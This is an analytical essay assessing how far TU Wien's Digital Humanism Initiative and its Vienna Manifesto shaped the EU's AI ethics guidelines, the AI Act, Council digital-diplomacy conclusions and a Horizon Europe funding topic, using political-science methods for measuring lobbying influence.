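# The Digital Humanism Initiative's influence on European AI policy and the AI Act

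## The Vienna initiative, EU lawmaking and the evidence for influence

The Digital Humanism Initiative is an international network of academics and practitioners based at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Its founding text, the Vienna Manifesto of May 2019, sets out eleven principles on technology, democracy and human rights. Its members want digital technology to serve human needs and values, and they want to affect policy as well as research. The European Union produced ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and then a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. EU institutions describe their aim as "human-centric" AI, meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights and dignity. This aim is consistent with the manifesto, but judging whether the Vienna network influenced the EU's choices requires some knowledge of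 the network, how the EU makes law, and what political scientists accept as evidence of influence.

### The workshop and the manifesto

The initiative began with Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist who worked on e-commerce and recommender systems. According to his TU Wien profile page, *Hannes Werthner*, he was dean from 2016 to 2019 and started several initiatives, including this one. TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics organised the first workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), a local research funder, and the city's department for economic affairs. More than 100 people attended from universities, government bodies, companies and civil society. According to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, the idea of a manifesto came up in the closing session, and the participants finished the text online over the following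 weeks. From the start, they hoped "to influence societal and policy decision making".

The manifesto has more than thirty authors, including Werthner, Edward Lee of UC Berkeley, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. More than 1,000 people have since signed it, a respectable number, but signing takes little effort and the total does not show who in Brussels read the text.

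Three of the eleven principles in TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) bear directly on law. The manifesto calls for effective regulation "based on a broad public discourse" to secure accurate predictions, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. It wants regulators to intervene against technology monopolies, on the grounds that concentrated market power stifles innovation, and says governments should not leave all decisions to markets. It also says that humans must continue to make any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights, and that automated systems should only support them. Read literally, this rules out fully automated decisions about someone's rights, whatever the safeguards. The remaining principles concern democracy and inclusion, privacy and free speech, research across disciplines, the responsibilities of universities, researchers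 and practitioners, and education from an early age.

The manifesto calls on politicians and professional societies "all around the globe" and does not refer to the European Union. It contains no draft article, risk category or enforcement body that one could later look for in a statute.

The initiative is fairly loosely organised. According to TU Wien's *Committee*, nearly forty people sit on the steering committee, chaired by Stefan Woltran of TU Wien, and the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning handles daily operations. Many members also work through other organisations, including Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US group, and Clara Neppel of IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

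The city of Vienna also had its own digital humanism project. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (Mayer and Strassnig, 2020) describes a study that the city commissioned in 2018, before the workshop, to map local activities that could contribute to a digital strategy in line with its "humanistic tradition", with digital humanism as the guiding vision. Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig of the WWTF co-wrote both that study and the manifesto. The city's project and the university network began separately but shared people, a funder and a slogan.

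### How the EU makes a law

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each examine and amend it, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text. In the Parliament, a committee prepares the position and one member, the rapporteur, leads the negotiating team. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the member states' ambassadors take up the sensitive ones, according to *The ordinary legislative procedure*, from the Council of the EU. The Council may also adopt a "general approach", an early indication of its political position.

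The Parliament and the Council usually resolve their differences in trilogues, informal meetings in which their negotiators settle the text with the Commission taking part. The treaties do not mention these meetings, yet most of the bargaining happens there. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term, when only 118 of 415 legislative files were concluded without one. The negotiators work from a four-column document that shows each institution's position and the developing compromise. After each meeting the Parliament's team reports back to its committee, but Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks, and the EU's court has observed that the patchy minutes do little to remedy the lack of transparency. The Parliament and the Council must still formally approve the result. The Parliament can in principle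 amend it at that point, though doing so would reopen the negotiation.

Outside influence on EU lawmaking is hard to detect. A group can lobby the Commission before a draft exists, a national ministry, a member of the Parliament, or negotiators in the last days of a trilogue. Amendments in the Parliament are recorded with names and dates, but a conversation that changes a sentence in the trilogue compromise text may leave no public trace.

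### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council agreed its general approach in December 2022, the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and negotiators reached a provisional deal that December. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed in May. The Act was published on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates and bans the practices in the highest category. The original Act banned eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The 2026 amendment added a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material. The next category is high-risk systems, which must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and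 human oversight before providers may sell them. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include exam scoring, credit scoring, software that sorts job applications, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. The Act also sets transparency duties. For example, people should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers must mark certain artificial content. Most other AI systems face no new obligations.

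The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. Their providers must supply technical documentation and information about training data, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

These rules were originally due to take effect in stages. The prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most other provisions, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment, were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules.

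The Commission's 2021 proposal already ranked risks from "unacceptable" downwards, whereas the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models later, as the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records. So if the Vienna network helped shape the risk-based design, it must have done so before April 2021. Its later campaigning could only have defended that design or altered its details. After 2021 there was more scope to influence the rules on general-purpose models, but more companies and governments were also trying to do so.

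### What counts as influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, uses a common definition of influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with her preferences. This definition is causal because it implies that the same decision would not have been made, or would at least have been less likely, without the actor's efforts.

Suppose a court orders a town council in February to cut air pollution, and in March the council's engineers put the closure of the main street to cars in their plans. In May a cycling club writes to ask for the same closure, and in June the council votes for it. The street would have closed even if the club had stayed silent, though the club seems powerful if one looks only at its letter and the vote. Suppose also that the mayor received the club in April and later praised it warmly in a speech. The meeting shows that the club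 had access and the speech shows that the mayor recognised its work, but neither shows that the club changed the vote.

Political scientists have three main methods for doing better than this. In the first, process tracing, researchers establish what a group wanted, what it did to get it, whom it reached, how those people responded, and how much of the demand ended up in the decision. Dür's example is a 1995 study by Maria Green Cowles of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of business leaders, and the Single European Act, the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles based her case on the group's access to key decision-makers, the reappearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the match in timing. Done well, process tracing lets a researcher test rival explanations against the details of the case. Its great weakness is that a researcher may find no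 evidence of lobbying that took place in private and wrongly conclude that none happened, which is an obvious risk with trilogues.

Attributed influence is simpler to measure, because a survey can ask groups to rate their own or one another's influence, or ask expert observers to rate it. This method's advantage is that well-informed respondents take every channel into account, including those that left no documents. But it measures perceptions, and a group may exaggerate its influence to please its members or understate it to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, Dür notes, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations. Such bias is a concern for the Vienna network, because much of the recorded evidence of its effects comes from its own members and from TU Wien.

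Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what it got. In its simplest form, a researcher places the group's ideal outcome *P* and the actual decision *F* on the same scale and measures the distance between them, |*P* − *F*|. A smaller distance means greater success. The method works for large numbers of cases and can detect influence through hidden channels, since influence should show in the outcome whichever channel it took. But it cannot easily rule out other causes of a match, and the cycling club gets a perfect score on this measure. It can also understate influence. A group that prevents a much worse decision may have made a large difference even if the outcome is far from its ideal. Dür calls this the problem of counteractive lobbying, and it applies to any campaign to defend a law that others are trying to weaken.

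Researchers still use preference attainment despite these problems. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* describes a study of 56 EU policy issues that used it as one of two measures and drew on interviews with Commission officials and interest representatives. The study found that citizen groups did better than business at getting issues onto the EU's agenda. An academic network is not quite a citizen group, but the finding is a reason not to dismiss the Vienna initiative merely because it lacks a corporate lobbying budget. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) addresses a different gap in the research. Most studies look at issues on which groups actively lobby, so little is known about how often groups get what they want without lobbying.

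Dür advises combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. He admits that this is difficult when the two methods disagree. For the Digital Humanism Initiative and the AI Act, agreement between the two texts is by far the easiest thing to establish, since both are public. The main risk is therefore overestimating the initiative's influence.

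### A movement without clear edges

Even with complete records of who said what to whom, it would be hard to decide which ideas count as the Vienna network's own. Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna and a member of the initiative's steering committee, writes in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024) that the field has no universally accepted definition and that it is not always clear how to tell it apart from similar endeavours. He lists several of these, including human-centred computing, the philosophy of technology, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technologies develop). In his view, digital humanism differs from them because it treats issues such as privacy, AI ethics and monopoly power as connected problems, and because it wants to build better technology as well as criticise what exists.

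The idea that AI should respect human dignity or remain under human oversight could have reached an EU document from the Vienna initiative, but it could as easily have come from human rights law or any of the neighbouring fields. Prem's table of the movement's current topics also runs from the automation of work to geopolitics, and a programme that broad will agree with some part of almost any law on digital technology. A match with the AI Act on a general value is therefore weak evidence of influence, because one would expect it even if EU lawmakers had never heard of the manifesto.

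Use of the term "digital humanism" does not establish the initiative's influence either. Prem traces the term to a 2011 book by Milad Doueihi, *Pour un humanisme numérique*, and to a 2017 exhibition at Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts. The city of Vienna uses it, and so does the European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT), an EU-funded project distinct from the network. An official who writes "digital humanism" in a document quite possibly got the phrase from the manifesto's circle, but the phrase alone does not show that. The influence of individuals is similarly hard to attribute. If Rotenberg or Neppel persuades a member of the Parliament to change an amendment, the credit might belong to the Vienna initiative, to their employer, or to neither.

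Evidence that could overcome these problems would have to be much more specific than shared values. It would show that, before the text changed, the network asked someone working on it for something few others were demanding. Ideally, that person would also explain why the text changed.

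## The manifesto compared with the 2019 EU guidelines and the AI Act

The EU's ethics guidelines for AI and the Vienna Manifesto both appeared in the spring of 2019, but the guidelines came first, so the similarities between them don't show that the manifesto influenced the guidelines. Both texts put people at the centre of technology and call for humans to keep some control over automated systems.

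### The order of events

The European Commission set out its AI strategy on 25 April 2018 in a communication, a policy paper without legal force. In June 2018 it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Smuha, who coordinated the group. The group's 52 members had to write ethics guidelines and separate policy and investment recommendations. They published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

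The guidelines were published on the Monday after the Vienna workshop ended, and the manifesto did not appear until May. The manifesto therefore cannot have shaped the guidelines, and the workshop could have done so only through changes made over that weekend. The cut-off for influence was probably earlier still, since the final version kept many core elements of the December 2018 draft, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The expert group reduced five ethical principles to four and ten requirements to seven, but the draft already contained the human-centric approach and the demand for human oversight.

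The guidelines may have influenced the manifesto, which was finished after they were public. Someone who later joined the network may also have spoken to a member of the expert group in 2018 or sent in one of the 500 comments. That would be one person's influence before the network existed, and it would need its own evidence. The Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the manifesto, so the dates alone do not rule out influence on the Act.

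### Where "human-centric" came from

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defines human-centric AI in its glossary as an approach in which human values always come first and people develop AI to increase citizens' well-being, never for its own sake. The group derived the idea from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which it read as giving the human being "a unique status of primacy". It also pointed to the 1997 Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on biology and medicine, as an earlier attempt to protect that primacy as technology changed.

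The expert group's draft took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and credited the project by name. AI4People had reviewed principles from six sources, including the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal Declaration, a House of Lords report and the Commission's own ethics advisers. It sorted them under four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added a fifth, "explicability", which covers the ability to understand a system and accountability for it. Floridi and three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, also belonged to the expert group.

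AI4People is a useful standard of comparison for the Vienna network because the dates fit, the same people worked on both texts, and the later text acknowledges the earlier one.

### What the two texts ask for

The final guidelines rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these the group derived seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

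1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

Like the guidelines, the manifesto includes privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and inclusion among its principles, and its demand for "prediction accuracy" overlaps with their requirement of robustness. The guidelines are more practical. Their requirements include a fallback plan in case a system fails and accessibility for people with disabilities, and they come with an assessment list that organisations tested between June and December 2019. The environment is also among their requirements, whereas the manifesto mentions ecological damage only in its preamble. In *Ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI"*, a brief for the Centre for European Policy, a German think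 tank, Gasparotti and Hoffmann called the guidelines a useful first step but complained of a shortage of concrete examples, though the manifesto has far fewer.

The manifesto goes further than the guidelines on politics and universities. Its call for action against technology monopolies has no counterpart in the guidelines' seven requirements. It also states that universities have a special responsibility as places of critical thought, that computer scientists must work with the social sciences and humanities, and that new curricula should combine these subjects. The expert group's draft recommends training in trustworthy AI for managers, developers, users and employers, which is much narrower than reforming the education of engineers.

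The two texts are also addressed to different readers. The guidelines are voluntary advice for anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, and the draft presents them as no substitute for regulation. The manifesto states that governments must establish effective laws. The EU later legislated, as the manifesto had urged, but the manifesto was far from the only call for regulation.

### From "not replace" to human oversight

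The manifesto's most specific demand concerns automated decisions, so it allows a better test. Where a decision could affect human rights, automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it". The expert group's December draft was weaker, because human review would come after the system had decided. The draft would give people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to opt out, and to have humans review "decisions made by AI systems".

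In the final version, the group listed three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity and effects, and decide when and whether to use it. *Building trustworthy AI* (2019), by the law firm Freshfields, explained the underlying principle of autonomy as AI complementing people and leaving room for human choice. This is close to the manifesto in tone but does not reserve any particular decision for a person.

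Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. Its software scores the CVs and rejects the lowest 1,800 before anyone reads them.

Under the manifesto, the software may rank the applicants but not reject them. A biased filter can violate an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination, so each rejection has the "potential to affect" human rights and a person must make it. At two minutes each, the 1,800 rejections would take a recruiter 60 hours, and the company presumably bought the software to avoid that work. The recruiter might instead look at the ranking and reject the bottom 1,800 with one click. The manifesto requires decision-makers to be responsible and accountable, but it does not specify how much attention a person must pay before the decision counts as human.

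Under the guidelines, the company could keep the automatic rejections and put a human on the loop. For example, a recruiter might compare rejection rates for men and women each week and read a sample of the rejected CVs. The company should also be able to explain its rejections and should offer unsuccessful applicants some form of redress. The guidelines do not oblige the company to do any of this.

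The AI Act classifies software that sorts job applications as high-risk and therefore requires human oversight. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to design the filter so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand its limitations, watch for the tendency to trust its output too readily, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the company must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that it is using the system. Neither article requires a person to read or decide on each application. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, the filter will still be allowed to reject 1,800 people by itself, as long as a suitable person is able to intervene.

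The legislators could have written a stricter rule, as they did elsewhere in Article 14. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the article forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This is the closest the article comes to the manifesto's principle, and it does not cover recruitment.

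An EU law older than the manifesto also restricts the company's filter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract, but in those two cases the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Any resemblance to the Vienna principle in European law is probably due to the GDPR. On this demand, the AI Act follows the expert group's approach, and the manifesto did rather badly as measured by preference attainment.

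### How the guidelines entered the Act

The guidelines' influence on the Act is well documented. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. In its June 2023 position, the Parliament proposed an article setting out general principles for all AI systems, based on the same guidelines. The negotiators dropped that article. Instead, Recital 27 of the final Act refers to the 2019 guidelines, lists all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. This gives the principles less legal weight than the Parliament wanted, because a recital explains the reasons for a law and does not impose duties of its own.

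Article 1 lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the Act's purposes. "Trustworthy" appears in the title of the guidelines, and "human-centric" recurs throughout their December 2018 draft. The Act does not mention the Vienna Manifesto or digital humanism. Lawmakers often use ideas without naming their source, so this omission does not rule out influence, but the guidelines and their draft already account for the wording without the manifesto.

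### A shared vocabulary in Brussels

By the autumn of 2019, the language of human-centred technology was in common use. In September, the Open Society European Policy Institute, a philanthropic foundation's Brussels office, and BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, published their own manifesto. *A Human-Centric Digital Manifesto for Europe* (Pachl and Valenti, 2019) lists 28 contributing organisations, including Access Now, Privacy International and the World Wide Web Foundation. The workshops that led to it began in November 2018, five months before the Vienna workshop.

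Their manifesto overlaps with the Vienna text on democracy, privacy and inclusion. It also calls for action against concentrated market power, the demand that most clearly separates Vienna from the expert group. It is much more specific than the Vienna text on all of these points. Pachl and Valenti's contributors wanted the next Commission to change the turnover thresholds in EU merger law so that regulators could catch large firms buying small rivals to suppress future competition. For automated decisions, they wanted binding legislation, impact assessments throughout a system's life, and a list of areas where such systems would be banned, with policing and migration the most likely candidates.

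One of the AI Act's bans concerns predicting that an individual will commit a crime. The Act also requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. These provisions match the consumer groups' manifesto more closely than any provision matches the Vienna Manifesto. This does not prove that the consumer groups caused them, for the reasons Dür gives about preference attainment. But if one had to credit a 2019 manifesto with part of the Act, the consumer groups' manifesto would be the better candidate. It was addressed to the Commission, and Ursula Pachl had a seat on the expert group.

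### Who knew whom

TU Wien lists 32 authors for the Vienna Manifesto, none of whom was among the expert group's 52 members. But the group included two academics from Vienna, Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. Köszegi publicised the group's work among computer scientists while the draft guidelines were out for comment, in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article for the magazine of a European research consortium.

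The two could not have represented the network in Brussels in 2018 because it did not yet exist, and a later connection with it could not have influenced the guidelines. Köszegi and Hannes Werthner worked at the same university and may well have discussed the draft, but a shared employer is weak evidence that they did and no evidence that such a conversation changed the text. Ideas could just as well have passed from the expert group to the workshop.

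*When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018) is a better candidate for early influence. Two computer science bodies, Informatics Europe and the European council of the Association for Computing Machinery, published this report on automated decisions in March 2018. It made ten recommendations to policymakers. Its eleven authors included James Larus and Werthner, who both went on to write the Vienna Manifesto. Future members of the network were therefore advising the EU on AI a year before the workshop.

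They also reached relevant officials. On 15 March 2018, Larus chaired a panel on the report at a Brussels hotel, with two Commission officials taking part. *Recommendations on Machine-Learned ADM Presented to the European Commission in Brussels* (Informatics Europe, 2018) identifies them as Johannes Klumpers, head of the Commission's scientific advice mechanism, and Lucilla Sioli, a director in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy. The expert group later had its contact address at DG CONNECT, and Sioli went on to lead the EU's AI Office. The timing was good, since the Commission published its AI strategy less than six weeks later, in April. However, the strategy was presumably well advanced by mid-March, and ACM (2018), announcing the event, scheduled just one hour for it.

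Evidence that the Commission used the report is harder to find. In explaining where its principles came from, the expert group credits AI4People and does not mention Larus and colleagues. The report's most distinctive proposal was a new European agency to oversee the development and use of automated decision systems. The 2024 Act instead left most enforcement to national authorities and gave oversight of general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. This arguably matches the proposal in part, but it came six years later, after many others had proposed some kind of European supervisor. The report also warned that it was "dangerous" to outsource ethical questions to expert committees or to industry, but three months later the Commission appointed an expert committee that included industry representatives.

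None of the report's ten recommendations would reserve decisions for humans, as the manifesto's rule later did. The report noted that Article 22 of the GDPR already dealt with decisions about people, so it focused on applications that do not rely on personal information. Its education proposals did reappear in the manifesto, including interdisciplinary degrees, ethical training for engineers and an introduction to the subject at school. These are among the demands that the AI Act does not address.

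## Digital humanism in diplomacy and EU research funding

Digital humanism was an Austrian government policy before the EU took it up. Prem notes that Austria's 2020 coalition agreement listed it as a topic, less than a year after the Vienna Manifesto appeared. The phrase later appeared in a declaration by three foreign ministers, a note to the Council, Council conclusions and an EU research programme. Because it is much rarer than "human-centric", readers can trace it from one document to the next.

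### The Poysdorf Declaration

On 30 June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, Czechia and Slovakia met in Poysdorf, Lower Austria, and signed the Poysdorf Declaration on Digital Humanism. The three countries have cooperated since 2015 in the Slavkov, or Austerlitz, format. Vitt (2021), in *Digital Humanism*, an article for TU Wien's Faculty of Informatics, reports that the ministers welcomed the opportunities of digitalisation while insisting on respect for human rights, condemned the use of digital technology for disinformation, and called for human-centred technologies. A government could honour these principles while supporting almost any version of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two months earlier.

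Vitt describes the Digital Humanism Initiative but does not report that the declaration names the manifesto or that anyone from the network helped draft it. She was writing for the university that hosts the network, so she would have had good reason to mention either. Hannes Raffaseder, a board member of St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences who is not among the manifesto's authors, offered "discussion inputs" during the drafting, according to the university's *Poysdorf Declaration for Digital Humanism*.

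Raffaseder also spoke at a symposium held alongside the ministers' meeting, as did Christoph Thun-Hohenstein, director of the Museum of Applied Arts. The museum had used the term "digital humanism" in its 2017 exhibition, so the ministries could have picked it up there. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Marc Benioff of Salesforce gave video keynotes, even though digital humanism's proponents in Vienna want regulators to act against technology monopolies.

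Prem writes that digital humanism "led to multinational political agreements" and cites Poysdorf as the example. He is probably right that the movement had made the term familiar in Austrian politics by then, but he does not say who introduced it to the foreign ministry.

### The Brussels workshop and the note to the Council

The network's role is much clearer in the next step, a workshop on "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence" that the three governments held in Brussels on 3 March 2022. They held it in cooperation with the WWTF, the Viennese research funder where the manifesto's co-authors Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig worked.

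The programme in Plattform Industrie 4.0's *Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence* lists a fifteen-minute remote introduction to digital humanism by Erich Prem, followed by a fifty-minute panel on policy. The panellists were Roberto Viola, director-general of DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for the AI Act; Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act; and three officials from the Austrian, Slovak and Czech governments. Stampfer then chaired a panel on a roadmap for European research and shared the closing remarks with an Austrian ambassador.

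The event gave an academic network excellent access to policymakers. The Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act only in June 2023, so Benifei still had time to act on anything he heard. However, the programme lists the WWTF and TU Wien speakers on the research panel and does not show what anyone asked Viola or Benifei to do.

The three governments reported on the workshop that May in a two-page note, the Council of the European Union's *High-level workshop on “Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence”* (2022). They wrote that all participants agreed that digital humanism was important in EU digital policies, particularly in international forums and negotiations on technical standards. The participants also concluded that human rights were "increasingly undermined and at risk" and that laws should be up to date and reflect a human-centric approach. The governments themselves called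 for "clear rules" that would promote innovation and protect human rights throughout the life of a technology.

The governments did not ask for any change to the AI Act, and their note does not mention it. This is surprising, because the workshop had AI in its title and the Council was then working out its position on the Act, which it agreed in December. They could have asked for a longer list of high-risk systems, or for the manifesto's rule that humans must make any decision affecting human rights. Researchers could then have checked later drafts for either change. Almost any version of the Act would satisfy a call for clear rules that respect human rights, so researchers cannot measure preference attainment here.

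### The Council conclusions of 2022 and 2023

In July 2022 the foreign ministers of all the member states adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2022), a political statement without the force of law. None of its 30 points contains the phrase "digital humanism". The ministers welcomed declarations on digital government and democracy from Tallinn, Berlin and Lisbon, but did not welcome the Poysdorf declaration.

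One passage in the Council's text does look like the work of the three governments. Their May note called for a human rights-based approach to "the whole life cycle" of digital technologies, which it listed as "design, development, deployment and use". Less than eight weeks later, the Council called for the same approach and listed the same four stages in the same order. A match this specific suggests borrowing or a common source, possibly the discussion paper on human rights and new technologies that the three governments and Slovenia had circulated in January. But the life-cycle language does not come from the manifesto, and the High-Level Expert Group had already used similar terms in its 2019 guidelines. The match shows at most that the three governments contributed a sentence to a diplomatic text.

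The phrase itself appeared a year later in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU Digital Diplomacy* (2023). Ministers called for a risk-based approach and regular human rights impact assessments, so that digital technologies would comply with human rights in a way that fitted "the vision of digital humanism" and protected human dignity. The phrase occurs only once in the sixteen points, and the ministers did not define it. Still, every EU government accepted it, which is recognition for an idea that had been a slogan in one city four years earlier.

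The Council had taken its position on the AI Act six months before the conclusions, so they could not have shaped it. The Act's risk-based design also predated them, and they concerned the EU's dealings with the rest of the world.

Austria is the most likely source of the phrase, but its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, did not claim credit for it. He had signed the Poysdorf Declaration, yet his report to the Austrian cabinet, BMEIA's *EU; Tagung des Rates für Auswärtige Angelegenheiten am 26. Juni 2023; Bericht* (2023), lists the human-centred and human rights-based approach among the points that member states stressed and does not mention digital humanism. Diplo, an organisation that works on digital diplomacy, judged that the EU's international digital strategy of June 2025 had shifted from the values of the 2023 conclusions towards security and competition.

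### The Horizon Europe topic

Digital humanism had a more practical effect on research funding. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, invites applications under topics described by the Commission. One of them, HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-03, was titled "Digital Humanism – Putting people at the centre of the digital transformation". It offered a "coordination and support" grant, which mainly pays for networks, events and shared tools.

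*Digital Humanism*, a topic text in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, defines digital humanism as a continuing search for "a European answer to keep up high civilization standards" inherited from the Enlightenment and the humanist era. An engineer would struggle to apply this definition to software. The text cites Shoshana Zuboff, the American critic of "surveillance capitalism", but not the Vienna Manifesto.

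Applicants had to build a network of computing experts, sociologists, ethnologists and specialists in fundamental rights, and to write recommendations and roadmaps. They also had to devise indicators of progress on the EU's declaration on digital rights and principles, a political statement on matters such as inclusion, freedom of choice and safety. The Commission wanted to use this work in a 2026 review of the Digital Decade, its programme of digital targets.

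Some of the EU topic's wording probably came from Vienna. The WWTF's *Digital Humanism* describes a wish to preserve a civilisation based on human rights, the rule of law, free debate grounded in facts and a "social market economy". The EU topic's expected outcomes, as reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Digital Humanism* (2024), also name the rule of law and the "social market economy", along with fundamental rights and social partnership, among the European standards that should carry over to digital technology. The EU treaties also mention a social market economy, and either the WWTF text or the EU topic may be the source of the other's wording. Still, this overlap is more specific than any between the manifesto and the AI Act.

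The order of events is also consistent with influence. At the 2022 workshop, Stampfer's panel discussed a roadmap for European research in digital humanism, and the workshop programme included the head of a Commission department that handles much of the EU's digital research funding. The Commission's 2023–24 work programme then included a topic named digital humanism. In process tracing, these events count as a demand, a suitable person to receive it and a matching result.

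An official's explanation of why the Commission chose the topic is missing. Slides in the European Commission's *Digital Humanism and human compatible technologies* describe the topic as due to be "re-introduced" through an amendment to the work programme, so it had dropped out at some stage and someone wanted it restored. One slide includes the unanswered question of whether a key group of actors is driving the topic. The slides also link it to the Digital Decade and the declaration on digital rights, which gave the Commission its own reasons to fund such a project.

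Twenty-three teams applied by the September 2024 deadline, and the Commission funded one of them. The topic had a budget of €1.5 million, about 2% of the €72.5 million for the wider call. The number of applicants suggests that digital humanism had found supporters well beyond Vienna, though researchers often adopt a call's vocabulary to win funding.

### EUDHIT

The winning project was the European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT), which runs from May 2025 to October 2027. Its grant is presumably close to the full €1.5 million, since only one project was funded. CORDIS's *Promoting digital humanism principles for an inclusive society* lists the coordinator as a small or medium-sized company in Vienna's seventh district, probably eutema, the consultancy whose email address Prem gives in his 2024 paper. Prem also presented EUDHIT in slides for a 2026 summer school.

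One partner is the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a Slovak research institute. KInIT's *EUDHIT* lists Mária Bieliková, who was on Stampfer's research panel in 2022, as a member of the institute's project team. TU Wien also lists EUDHIT among its digital humanism activities. The connection between the workshop and the project is thus even easier to trace through the people involved than through the phrase "digital humanism".

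EUDHIT is meant to give companies frameworks, standards and tools for building systems in line with digital humanism, advise policymakers, steer investment towards suitable technologies, and measure progress with indicators. Experts in computing, law, sociology, economics and other fields are to tackle open problems in joint working groups. KInIT is responsible for training, symposia and networking events for start-ups and other firms. Companies presented their success stories at the first symposium in October 2025, according to CAIML, TU Wien's AI centre.

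The call required policy recommendations, but neither CORDIS nor KInIT lists any from the project so far. *Key statements and conclusions from DigHum2025*, published in August 2025, came from a conference of TU Wien, the WWTF and the Digital Enlightenment Forum, not from EUDHIT. It rejects the view that technology develops along a fixed path and calls for technologies and social institutions to evolve together. These conclusions are too general to guide an amendment.

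People from the Vienna circle probably helped put digital humanism on the EU's research agenda. This influence is modest but real, since the money pays for people to meet and work on the idea for two and a half years. This is not the same as influencing the AI Act, because a funding topic places duties on the team that wins the grant, while a legal rule binds every company that sells a high-risk system. EUDHIT also started nine months after the Act entered into force, so it could only affect later decisions.

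### The three governments in 2026

On 10 February 2026 the heads of government of Austria, Czechia and Slovakia met in Bratislava to prepare for an EU leaders' retreat. In the Government of Slovakia's *S3 Summit Declaration* (2026), they expressed "deep concern" about Europe's loss of competitiveness and made economic strength their "top priority this year and years to come". They wanted cheaper energy, changes to emissions trading, help for carmakers and fewer administrative burdens. The declaration does not mention digital humanism or human rights.

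Their only reference to digital policy was a call to implement the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital law. The package included the proposal that became the AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

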